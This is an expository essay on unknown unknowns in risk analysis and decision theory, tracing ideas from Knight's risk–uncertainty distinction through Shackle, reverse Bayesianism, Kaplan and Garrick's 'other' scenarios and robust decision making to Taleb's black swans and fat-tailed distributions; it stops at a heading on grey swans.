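# Unknown unknowns in risk analysis and decision theory, from Knight to Aven

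## Knight's distinction and the outcomes nobody listed, 1921 to 1961

An unknown unknown is an event that nobody assessing a situation has thought of. It appears on no list of outcomes, so nobody has assigned it a probability, not even a low one. In a more familiar kind of ignorance, people know what might happen but not how likely it is. For example, a gambler who suspects that a die is loaded does not know the chance of a six, but still counts it among the possible outcomes. Feduzi and Runde (2014), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, imagine a gambler who has never heard of seven-sided dice and is unwittingly rolling one. For this gambler a seven is an unknown unknown, although on a symmetrical die it comes up on average once in seven rolls.

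An unknown unknown therefore need not be rare. It also depends on the person, since anyone who knew the die would expect sevens. Feduzi and Runde give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a real example. Few people had imagined airliners as missiles, but the North American Aerospace Defense Command had considered the idea two years earlier and had run simulations of it. More evidence or imagination could have uncovered that possibility in advance. Other events may be so new that nothing known beforehand points to them.

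Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press conference in 2002, though engineers and project managers already used it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list other names for the idea, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics, "state space uncertainty" in philosophy and "bolts from the blue" in management theory. Most accounts start with the American economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. His distinction is mainly about missing probabilities, and scholars dispute how far it also covers missing outcomes.

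### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgments into three kinds by how well a person can group similar cases. An *a priori* probability comes from calculation. Every throw of a perfect die is like every other, so the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. A statistical probability comes from counting. An insurer can't deduce the chance that a building will burn down, but can count the fires among many roughly similar buildings. The third kind, an estimate, has no such group behind it. In Knight's example, a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory works through the figures and forms an opinion about the outcome, but the case is too unlike any other for past cases to show how often such opinions are wrong.

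Knight admitted that the distinction is one of degree. Nothing is absolutely unique, and one could always count successful and unsuccessful factory extensions by defining "similar" loosely enough. He still used "risk" for what people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. In a perfectly competitive economy, prices fall to costs, leaving no profit for the owner of a business. Chance alone does not change this, as Knight showed with an example from the economist von Mangoldt. No champagne producer knows which bottles will burst in the cellar, but the proportion is known and nearly constant, so the loss is a fixed cost like glass or labour, and the customer pays for it. If five bottles in a hundred burst, the price of the other ninety-five covers the cost of all hundred. A producer too small to have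 a steady proportion of losses can pool them with other producers, as businesses do through fire insurance.

A business cannot pool the errors in its estimates. It commits itself to wages and other costs based on a guess about the price its product will later sell for. If everyone knew the probabilities, rivals would bid for the same labour and materials until the average gain disappeared. When nobody can calculate the right bid, what the business receives can differ from what it paid. The difference, positive or negative, goes to whoever made the judgment, and Knight took it to be the source of profit.

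Scholars still disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. In a common textbook reading, it means that no probabilities exist. Knight did write that the idea of an objectively measurable probability is "simply inapplicable" to business decisions, but he was just as firm that business people form probability judgments anyway and judge how far to trust them. The economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued in 1987 that Knight's decision-makers always have subjective probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" for cases where insurance fails because the insured party knows more than the insurer or takes less care once covered. This interpretation fits the champagne example well, but it fits less well with the passages where Knight defines his terms, because the reason he gives there is the lack of similar cases, not the behaviour of the insured.

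Richard Langlois and Metin Coşgel proposed in 1993 that under Knight's uncertainty the categories of outcome themselves are missing, so the entrepreneur has to decide what could happen before anyone can talk about how likely it is. If they are right, Knight's uncertainty is close to an unknown unknown. Knight did say that an estimate lacks any valid basis "for classifying instances", but instances are cases, and a manufacturer with no comparable cases may still have a good list of outcomes. Knight described unlisted events more plainly in a brief aside. After naming five ways in which people differ when they face uncertainty, he added a sixth factor "for completeness" before returning to the other five. This factor was occurrences so revolutionary, and so unexpected by anyone, that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

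### Betting odds and Ellsberg's urn

Frank Ramsey in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and Leonard Savage in 1954 denied that Knight's uncertainty needed separate treatment. They took probability to be a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what they know. A person's willingness to bet reveals this subjective probability. Suppose the manufacturer would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the new factory succeeds. Then the manufacturer's probability of success is 0.3, whether or not any similar factory exists. Someone who pays 30 cents for that ticket and 80 cents for one worth a dollar if the factory fails has spent $1.10 and will get back exactly one dollar. To avoid such certain losses, the prices of all the tickets have to add up to one dollar, so the probabilities have to add up to one.

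Knight had conceded much of this. He described a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not that they are in the proportion three to one. If that man has to bet, Knight wrote, he must treat the chances as equal. Knight also thought that in a single isolated case, people would act the same way whether or not the uncertainty was measurable. If so, his distinction matters to an insurer with thousands of policies but hardly at all to a person making one decision.

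Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, produced the standard counterexample in 1961 with urns much like Knight's. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a colour and an urn, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour is right. Most people Ellsberg informally asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they wanted to draw from the first urn. No subjective probabilities can produce that pattern. A player who prefers the first urn for either colour would have to think that red and black each have a chance below 0.5 in the second urn, but those chances must add up to one because every ball is red or black.

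Defenders of Savage's theory have called these people irrational. Another possible conclusion is that a single number does not capture everything a person knows about a bet. The player in Ellsberg's example knows every colour the urn could contain but lacks information about their proportions. Ellsberg's result therefore supports part of Knight's distinction but does not address events that nobody has listed.

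### Savage's small world and the yellow ball

That event is a problem for the form of the theory. Savage described a decision by means of acts, states of the world and consequences. A state is one way the world might turn out, in enough detail to settle what each act would lead to. The person gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)* and each consequence a utility *u*, a number for how good it is, and picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

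EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · *u*(consequence of *a* in *s*), summed over all the states.

The sum runs over a closed list of states, exactly one of which is true, so nothing off the list can occur. Savage called such a simplified list a "small world" and did not think that people could extend it to life as a whole. He wrote that planning even a picnic or a game of chess in that way is beyond anyone's power.

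Feduzi and Runde show what happens when the list is wrong. A woman draws balls from an urn that she believes to contain only red and black ones, and after each draw she revises her estimate of the share of red. Then she draws a yellow ball. Bayes' rule, which governs such revisions, gives the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* as

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / P(*E*).

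If *H* is "the urn contains yellow balls" and its starting probability is zero, the top of the fraction is zero whatever she has seen. The bottom is also zero, because every hypothesis she entertained ruled out a yellow draw, so the fraction is undefined. In fact, she had never considered yellow, so she had not assigned it any probability, including zero. She has to write a new list, choose new starting probabilities and begin again, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover any of those steps. She has to repeat them if a green ball follows.

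As a standard precaution against this, statisticians advise never giving a probability of exactly zero to anything that is logically possible. Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule works well for colours a person can name, but to cover colours that have not come to mind, they would need to add an entry such as "any other colour" and assign it a probability.

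### Shackle's potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle worked on that entry from the late 1940s, and in 1961 he set out his theory as a list of axioms. He called the entry the residual hypothesis, which covers every answer the other hypotheses exclude, whether or not anyone has formulated it. The engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick later proposed a similar "other" category for risk analyses. But Shackle thought the entry was useless as long as people measured uncertainty by probability.

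Suppose the woman at the urn had set aside a probability of 0.02 for "any other colour". If she then decides that yellow deserves 0.1, the other 0.08 has to come from red and black, even if she has learned nothing about either. She also had no basis for choosing 0.02. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, adds that people tend to give such catch-all categories too little probability. Someone who estimates the overall probability of being late tomorrow will usually give a lower figure than the sum of their separate estimates for oversleeping, heavy traffic and running into a friend.

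Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead, using a number he called potential surprise. People ask themselves how surprised they would be if a thing happened, given how the world looks to them now. Zero means that nothing seems to stand in its way, and some maximum, say 10, means that it seems impossible. A person can wholly disbelieve any number of things at once, so the numbers need not add up to a fixed total. Under Shackle's axioms, the surprise attached to "*A* or *B*" is the smaller of the two values, whereas probability theory would add the chances of two rival outcomes. In the urn example, red and black might both have a value of 0, and "any other colour" might have a value of 7. When the yellow ball appears, yellow drops to 0 while red and black stay at 0. The axioms even allow a person to find every specific outcome somewhat surprising and only the residual hypothesis not surprising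 at all.

This freedom means the scale cannot always show which outcome is likelier. If the urn is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent black, neither colour would surprise anyone, so both sit at zero, the lowest value, even though red is likelier. A champagne producer or an insurer could not work with such a measure. Shackle meant it for what he called crucial experiments, which are unique choices, such as starting a business, that destroy their original circumstances, so no run of similar trials is possible.

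He also replaced expected utility in these cases. For each option, the decision-maker considers the most striking gain and the most striking loss, judged by both their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's illustration, an entrepreneur considers an opportunity that requires a $5,000 investment. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur finds the same pair for each alternative and chooses by comparing the pairs, ignoring all outcomes between the gain and the loss.

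Potential surprise was for a time a serious rival to expected utility, then fell into obscurity. Derbyshire searched the website of the journal *Risk Analysis* for Shackle's name or theory and found only two articles, both written or co-written by Derbyshire. The case for reviving the theory is that many risk scholars, including Terje Aven, now define risk by uncertainty about consequences rather than by expected values, and so need a measure that leaves room for surprises. Derbyshire also cites a practical precedent, Royal Dutch Shell's scenario planning in the 1970s and 1980s, which Shackle regarded in private letters as an application of his theory.

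The main modern example is the British response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government modelled the spread of the virus before it imposed a strict quarantine, and the early figures understated how fast cases were doubling. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week sooner would have saved 23,000 lives, and argues that a focus on the most arresting outcomes might have prompted immediate action. It might have, but the example only weakly supports the theory's treatment of unlisted events, because a fast-spreading epidemic was already on the list. A conventional analyst who gave the worst case its due weight could have reached the same decision. A quarantine also has an arresting worst case, in lost output, and Derbyshire concedes that Shackle never dealt directly with outcomes measured in different units.

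Derbyshire also concedes a point that matters more for the comparison with probability, which is that a discovery may change the reasons behind the old possibilities, and then their surprise values have to change too. Shackle's scale removes the need to change them merely to keep the total correct.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists who wanted to keep probabilities have tried to repair the theory instead. The best-known attempt is by Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2013. They build the list of states from the acts and consequences a person knows about. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states, one for each way of assigning a consequence to each act. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine. Their examples include Columbus, who could not have counted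 a new continent among the possible consequences of sailing west.

Their central assumption is that a discovery leaves a person's preferences unchanged as far as the old states are concerned. If two acts differ only in what they lead to in the old states, the person ranks them as before. It follows that the probabilities of the old states keep their ratios:

P_new(*s*) / P_new(*t*) = P_old(*s*) / P_old(*t*), for any old states *s* and *t* that had a positive probability.

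Suppose the woman at the urn had put the chance that the next ball is red at 0.6 and black at 0.4, and she now gives yellow 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between the old colours in their old proportions, so red falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and black to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Unlike on Shackle's scale, adding yellow lowers the numbers for the old colours, but both fall by the same fraction, so red is still one and a half times as likely as black. The rule is named after the reverse of this calculation. If she later learned that the next ball was not yellow, she would use Bayes' rule to divide both numbers by 0.9, which would return them to 0.6 and 0.4.

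This is sensible when the new possibility does not affect the relative likelihood of the old ones, but often it does. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposedly working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion should make an affair less likely relative to the two being just good friends, because it explains the visit in a way that fits friendship. Reverse Bayesianism would require that relative likelihood to stay the same.

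A defender can split the episode into two steps. The man first becomes aware of the party and keeps his ratios, and then he learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since he receives no further information after the first. They conclude that the rule holds where a discovery is irrelevant to the comparison, but is not a general requirement of rationality. Their conclusion seems right, and it leaves the man to judge whether the discovery is relevant.

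Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different difficulty for versions of the rule that cover overlapping descriptions as well as separate states. In the example, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, and therefore 0.5 to "a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally likely before, so by the ratio rule they must be equally likely now, which gives the second tenant a probability of zero that can never rise.

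The natural repair is to lower the probabilities of Bob and the landlord equally and raise that of "a tenant". Mahtani then considers a fair coin whose tails side, you believe, always shows a lion. You discover that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. The pattern of old and new possibilities is the same as in the flat example, but heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its share from the lion alone. No rule based only on the pattern can give the right answer in both cases. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that one needs an account of how the set of possibilities changes before choosing a rule for spreading belief over it. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt about one's starting probabilities can change the old ratios, because the discovery may make a rival set of starting probabilities look better.

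This does not determine how much probability yellow should get. The 0.1 in the example was an assumption, and 0.001 or 0.7 would be equally consistent with reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply anyone's starting probabilities either. The reply is logically fair, but it is little help to someone who has just drawn a yellow ball, and none to someone who has not drawn one yet and wonders how much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes.

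In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2014) do allow for people who expect to discover something they cannot now imagine, and who have beliefs about how likely that is. This comes close to restoring the entry for "something else", but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that such an entry has a clear meaning for the person who uses it. To define it as whatever is left over, the person would have to subtract the known possibilities from the whole set, which they cannot grasp. The same doubt applies to Shackle's residual hypothesis, although he required less of it, since its value did not have to add up with the others to a fixed total.

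## Missing accident scenarios and deep uncertainty, 1960s to 2000s

American defence contractors were discussing unknown unknowns by 1968. That year Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Hudson Drake of the aerospace company North American Rockwell argued that contractors had to solve "unanticipated unknowns" as well as known ones. People in the industry soon shortened the phrase to "unk-unks", more than thirty years before Rumsfeld's press conference. One example of an unknown unknown is the metal fatigue that caused de Havilland Comet airliners to crash in the 1950s.

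Engineers and policy analysts dealt with such events differently. Engineers who assessed nuclear plants kept using probabilities and added one more entry to their lists of accident scenarios, for everything they had left out. Policy analysts, who often could not agree on probabilities, stopped relying on a single set and looked for plans that would do acceptably well under many.

### Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category

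In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk from commercial nuclear plants by listing possible accidents and working out how likely each one was. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a general definition for work of this kind. To them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

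R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01 per cent, and the consequences include two injuries and $100,000 of damage. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common practice of multiplying probability by consequence to get a single number. A one in ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million both come to $100, but few people would treat them as the same risk.

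Kaplan and Garrick also imagined a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who says that the real list of accidents is infinite, so any finite list is incomplete. This critic worries only about the scenarios "you haven't thought of", and careful work on the others won't help. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argued that whatever people build instead will also have accidents that nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to prefer one option.

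That reply applies to gaps of any size. A coal plant and a new type of reactor both have unlisted accidents, but engineers have run coal plants for much longer, so the coal plant's list may have a smaller gap. To compare the two, an analyst would need an estimate of each gap. Kaplan and Garrick therefore added a single entry, *N* + 1, called "other", to cover all scenarios not on the list. They thought this would replace an emotional question with a quantitative one, namely how much probability to assign to this residual category.

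Shackle had objected that nobody has a basis for choosing that number. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has happened yet. They can use it in Bayes' rule like any other evidence.

The evidence is weaker than it may look. Suppose that 1,000 plant-years pass without an unlisted accident. The highest yearly probability *p* that still fits this record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the solution of

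(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 0.003, or 3 per 1,000 plant-years. At that rate a country with 100 plants would have an unlisted accident about every three years.

Bayes' rule can give a lower figure, but the result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the accident record. Suppose an analyst thinks that the true rate is either one accident in 1,000 plant-years or one in 100,000, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. After 1,000 plant-years without an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls to 27 per cent. If the analyst had initially given the higher rate a probability of 90 per cent, it would fall only to 77 per cent. Two analysts using the same accident-free record could therefore disagree widely.

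Another problem with the count of zero is that an accident leaves the "other" category as soon as it happens, because the analyst then adds it to the list. Kaplan and Garrick noted this and still regarded the zero as good evidence, but the count would be zero however many surprises there had been. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. An analyst who had never considered such a fire would have added it to the list afterwards and continued to record zero events under "other". The bound of 3 per 1,000 is valid only if the analyst fixed the list before the 1,000 years began. A record of how often past accidents were missing from the lists of their time would be more useful.

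The triplet for "other" also needs a consequence, but a clean record gives no information about how severe the first unlisted accident would be. This matters most if the losses have a fat tail, so that a few extreme accidents account for most of the total.

### The car that would not start

Analysts who lack data have to judge the size of the residual category themselves. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches, covering the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems".

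The psychologists showed the full tree to 93 college students and showed two smaller groups trees that lacked three of the six main branches. They warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, including "all other problems".

Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to "other" and a combined 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who did not see those three branches should have given about 47 per cent to "other" if they had allowed for what was missing. They gave 14 per cent and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

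| Group and missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have had and the first group of students gave it less than a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reported experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too did not adjust fully. In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely.

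The "correct" shares in this experiment come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, and some of the groups were small. The missing causes were also ordinary, such as a flat battery, and the students could have thought of them without the diagram. An accident that no engineer has imagined is harder to bring to mind, so analysts may underestimate it even more, but the experiment could not measure that.

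The same weakness may affect official studies. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. Its reasons included poor data and poor statistics. Kaplan's later definition of risk requires a complete set of triplets, or at least all the important ones, but an analyst has no sure way of knowing when the set is complete.

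### Deep uncertainty

For some decisions, people disagree about much more than the size of the residual category. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- which model describes how the system works
- which probabilities to give its uncertain quantities
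- how to value the possible outcomes

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, of the American policy research organisation RAND, took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still gives almost the same definition.

Warren Walker, a policy analyst, and colleagues define deep uncertainty as the highest of four levels of uncertainty. At the first level, the future is clear enough to plan for a single forecast. At the second, there are several possible futures with known probabilities, as in Knight's risk. At the third, there are a few plausible futures without probabilities. The fourth covers both cases with a great many plausible futures and cases where people know only that they do not know the future, which is where unknown unknowns belong.

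Conventional analysis starts with a forecast and finds the best plan for it. If the parties cannot agree on the forecast, they may never reach the plan. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with a plan and asking in which futures it would fail.

A town choosing between a low and a high levee shows why this can help. The costs below, in millions of dollars, include construction and flood damage. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan for that future.

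| | Mild future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low levee | cost 2, regret 0 | cost 30, regret 18 | 18 |
| High levee | cost 10, regret 8 | cost 12, regret 0 | 8 |

If the town wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible, it can choose the high levee without using probabilities. If the severe future has probability *p*, the expected cost is 2 + 28*p* for the low levee and 10 + 2*p* for the high levee. These are equal when *p* = 8/26, or about 31 per cent, and above that the high levee has the lower expected cost. Two council members who put the severe future at 40 and 80 per cent can therefore agree on the high levee. They would need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on different sides of 31 per cent.

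Both calculations need a finished table of plans, futures and costs, as Savage's theory did. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that decision theorists have mostly proposed new rules for choosing from such a table, whereas applied researchers put much of their effort into building it. The applied methods are therefore more relevant to outcomes that nobody has listed.

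### Robust decision making step by step

At RAND, Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making. The analysts and the people affected first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties outside their control, the relationships between the two and the measures of success. They then propose one or more plans, and a computer model calculates how each plan would perform in hundreds, thousands or millions of futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities.

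Next, the analysts look for the conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes. Helgeson discusses a simplified example of a closely related method, based on the reservoirs that serve Boston. The plan is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and it fails if the chance of meeting all demand for water in a given year drops below 95 per cent. The analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would cause this. Climate scientists then only have to judge whether the region is likely to become that dry, which is easier than forecasting its climate in detail. Finally, the analysts revise the plan to address its failures and test it again.

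Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the whole cycle on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. One plan, called No Increase, required both regions to hold emissions per unit of output steady after 2010, whatever the cost. The plan had low regret in most of the futures they first examined.

The analysts then had the computer search for futures in which No Increase did badly, starting from 500 random points. It found 1,502 futures, of which they discarded 837 because the population figures were implausible. In the worst of the remaining 665, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the plan wrecked the Southern economy. On one of the study's four measures of how well the world does, No Increase scored −7 per cent. The best alternative, which set a strict target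 only for the North, scored 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 points.

The revised plan, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it if the yearly cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's output. It did much better than No Increase when growth was fast and pollution was slow to fall. A new search still found a future in which it scored −10 per cent, compared with −2 per cent for the best alternative. In that future, unchecked pollution caused epidemics in the South, whose leaders placed no value on human health. Lempert and colleagues called this future perverse and said that real decision-makers might discard it or change the model.

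They offered the study as a demonstration and did not recommend a policy. Planners have since used the method for real problems, including water supply in the Colorado River Basin, where analysts worked out the best set of projects for each of many futures. Their plan starts with the projects that appeared in most of those sets and adds others depending on how conditions develop.

It is harder to show that such planning leads to better decisions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically assessed whether methods of this type suit complex problems, and checks several of them against two criteria in a made-up case. This tests what the methods can represent. Testing whether they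 improve decisions would require comparing the results of real plans made with and without them.

### Futures that are not in the model

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the advice of robust decision making seems sensible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. Suppose plan A does well in 900 of 1,000 futures and plan B in 600. This suggests that plan A is safer only if the 1,000 futures are a reasonable sample of what might happen. An analyst could make plan B look better by generating more futures that suit it. Minimising the largest regret avoids counting futures, but the choice may then depend on a single extreme future that someone decided to include.

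The larger problem for unknown unknowns is that every future comes from a model that somebody wrote. The computer can combine the model's elements in ways that its authors did not expect. In the worst case for No Increase, the South ended the century as far ahead of the North as the North is ahead of the South today, and Lempert and colleagues doubted that a group of experts would have thought of that. But the computer cannot add new elements. A million runs of a model with only red and black balls will never produce a yellow one. Lempert and colleagues recognised this, so they asked a group of people standing in for the public to imagine breaks with current trends, and then added those breaks to the model. The added surprises were still limited to what somebody could already imagine.

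The levee table could be wrong for this reason. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that dams and levees give people a false sense of security, so more of them build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. If the town's analysts missed this, the figure of 12 for the high levee in the severe future would be too low. The regrets and the 31 per cent threshold would also be wrong, and trying thousands of other flood heights would not reveal the mistake.

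Defenders of the method can reply that a plan need not anticipate the cause of an event if it can cope with the effect. A water company can test what happens if demand suddenly falls by 40 per cent without knowing what might make it fall. Lempert and colleagues hoped that a wide enough range of futures would include one close to whatever happened, even if the event came as a surprise.

They also favoured adaptive plans, which change as new information arrives. An earlier RAND method, assumption-based planning, is one way to design them. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, ask which could fail, and choose warning signs to monitor, called signposts. They decide in advance what to do if a signpost appears.

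For example, the town could build a low levee on a foundation wide enough for a higher one, and raise it if the river gauges show that floods are getting worse. Suppose this costs 4 in the mild future and 15 in the severe one. Its regrets are 2 and 3, so its largest regret is 3, compared with 8 for the high levee. The gauges would also detect a rise in the river from a cause that nobody had listed. But if a severe flood came before the town had raised the levee, the cost might be 32 and the regret 20. The town would also not detect the new houses on the flood plain unless someone had thought to monitor building as well as the river.

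## Taleb's black swans and the statistics of extremes, 2007 onward

A town that watches its river can still misjudge its flood risk, because the worst flood so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader, wrote about this kind of mistake in *The Black Swan* (2007), which sold more than three million copies. The title refers to Europeans who had seen only white swans and assumed all swans were white, until explorers found black ones in Australia.

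In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb defined a black swan as an event with three attributes:

- It lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it.
- Its impact is extreme.
- Afterwards, people make up explanations that make it look predictable.

Taleb's examples include the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be welcome. The term only partly overlaps with "unknown unknown". The yellow ball that the woman drew from her urn was an unknown unknown but not a black swan, because nothing important followed from it. Terje Aven later used "black swan" more widely, for any extreme event that surprises someone given what they know and believe at the time.

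### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describes a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days. Every meal strengthens its evidence that they care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the evening before the butcher comes. Another 1,000 days of meals would have increased that confidence without making the turkey any safer.

Taleb considers the slaughter of a turkey a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers. He wrote in a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, that the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective" black swan that would be the same for every observer.

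A friend of Taleb's bought a package of risky American home loans because 30 years of history supposedly showed that the trade was safe. Anyone who buys a loan knows that borrowers can default, so the friend misjudged the probability of default, whereas Taleb's turkey had no idea that slaughter was possible.

### When one case outweighs the rest

Past data are most misleading when a single case can dominate the total. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a random group of 1,000 people would barely change the group's total weight, but adding Bill Gates would, by Taleb's estimate, multiply its total wealth by more than 100,000. Taleb called the domain of quantities like weight and height "Mediocristan" and the domain of quantities like wealth, book sales and war deaths "Extremistan". Statisticians describe Mediocristan's distributions as thin-tailed and Extremistan's as fat-tailed.

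In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) contrasts height with wealth. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is about 2.05 metres each. If two strangers' wealth adds up to $36 million, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. This matters for insurance because one claim can exceed all the premiums when losses have a fat tail. Knight's champagne producers, by contrast, could pool their losses because the total consisted of many small breakages.

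The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. About one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average, and about one in a billion lies more than six above it. Doubling the threshold from three to six therefore cuts the tail more than a million-fold. The standard model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*L* / *x*)^α, for any *x* above a minimum value *L*.

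If α is 2, doubling the threshold cuts the chance only four-fold, and this is true of any threshold, however high.

A power law may not have a finite mean. Sorting the cases into bands, each starting at twice the value of the one before, shows why. If α is 1, each band holds half as many cases as the band below, but they are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There is no last band, so the mean is infinite. If α is 2, each band holds a quarter as many cases and adds half as much as the band below, so the mean is finite. The variance is still infinite because it depends on squared values. Each band holds a quarter as many cases, but their squares are four times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the variance.

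| α | Of the cases above a threshold, share above twice the threshold | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 1.5 × *L* | finite |
| 2 | 25% | 2 × *L* | infinite |
| 1.5 | 35% | 3 × *L* | infinite |
| 1.1 | 47% | 11 × *L* | infinite |
| 1 | 50% | infinite | infinite |

### Why past averages mislead

The average of past cases leaves out rare ones that have not happened yet, and in a power law these can account for much of the true mean. In the power law behind the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, about nine in ten cases lie below the mean. The average of a small sample is therefore usually too low, though one huge case can make it far too high. In a derivatives portfolio that Taleb examined, close to 99 per cent of the variation between 1988 and 2008 came from a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed. Anyone who studied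 a period without that day would have seen almost none of the danger.

Record values mislead in a similar way. A town that builds its levee to the height of the worst flood on record treats a higher flood as impossible, although the record flood must have broken an earlier record.

Taleb recommends estimating α from the data and then calculating the mean from it, since α also describes the part of the tail that nobody has seen. But a small error in α can change the mean greatly. In the table, the mean is 3 times the minimum when α is 1.5 and 11 times when α is 1.1. In 2008 Taleb reported that estimates of α from more than 40,000 samples of economic data were off by more than 1 on average, and called the consequences "monstrous". He is more optimistic in the 2020 book, where he writes that the error can be low for a simple power law.

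Taleb also described a circularity in the book's *Glossary*. People need data to identify the distribution, but they need to know the distribution to judge how much data is enough. A few observations may be enough if the distribution is normal, but they cannot establish that it is.

### Grey swans

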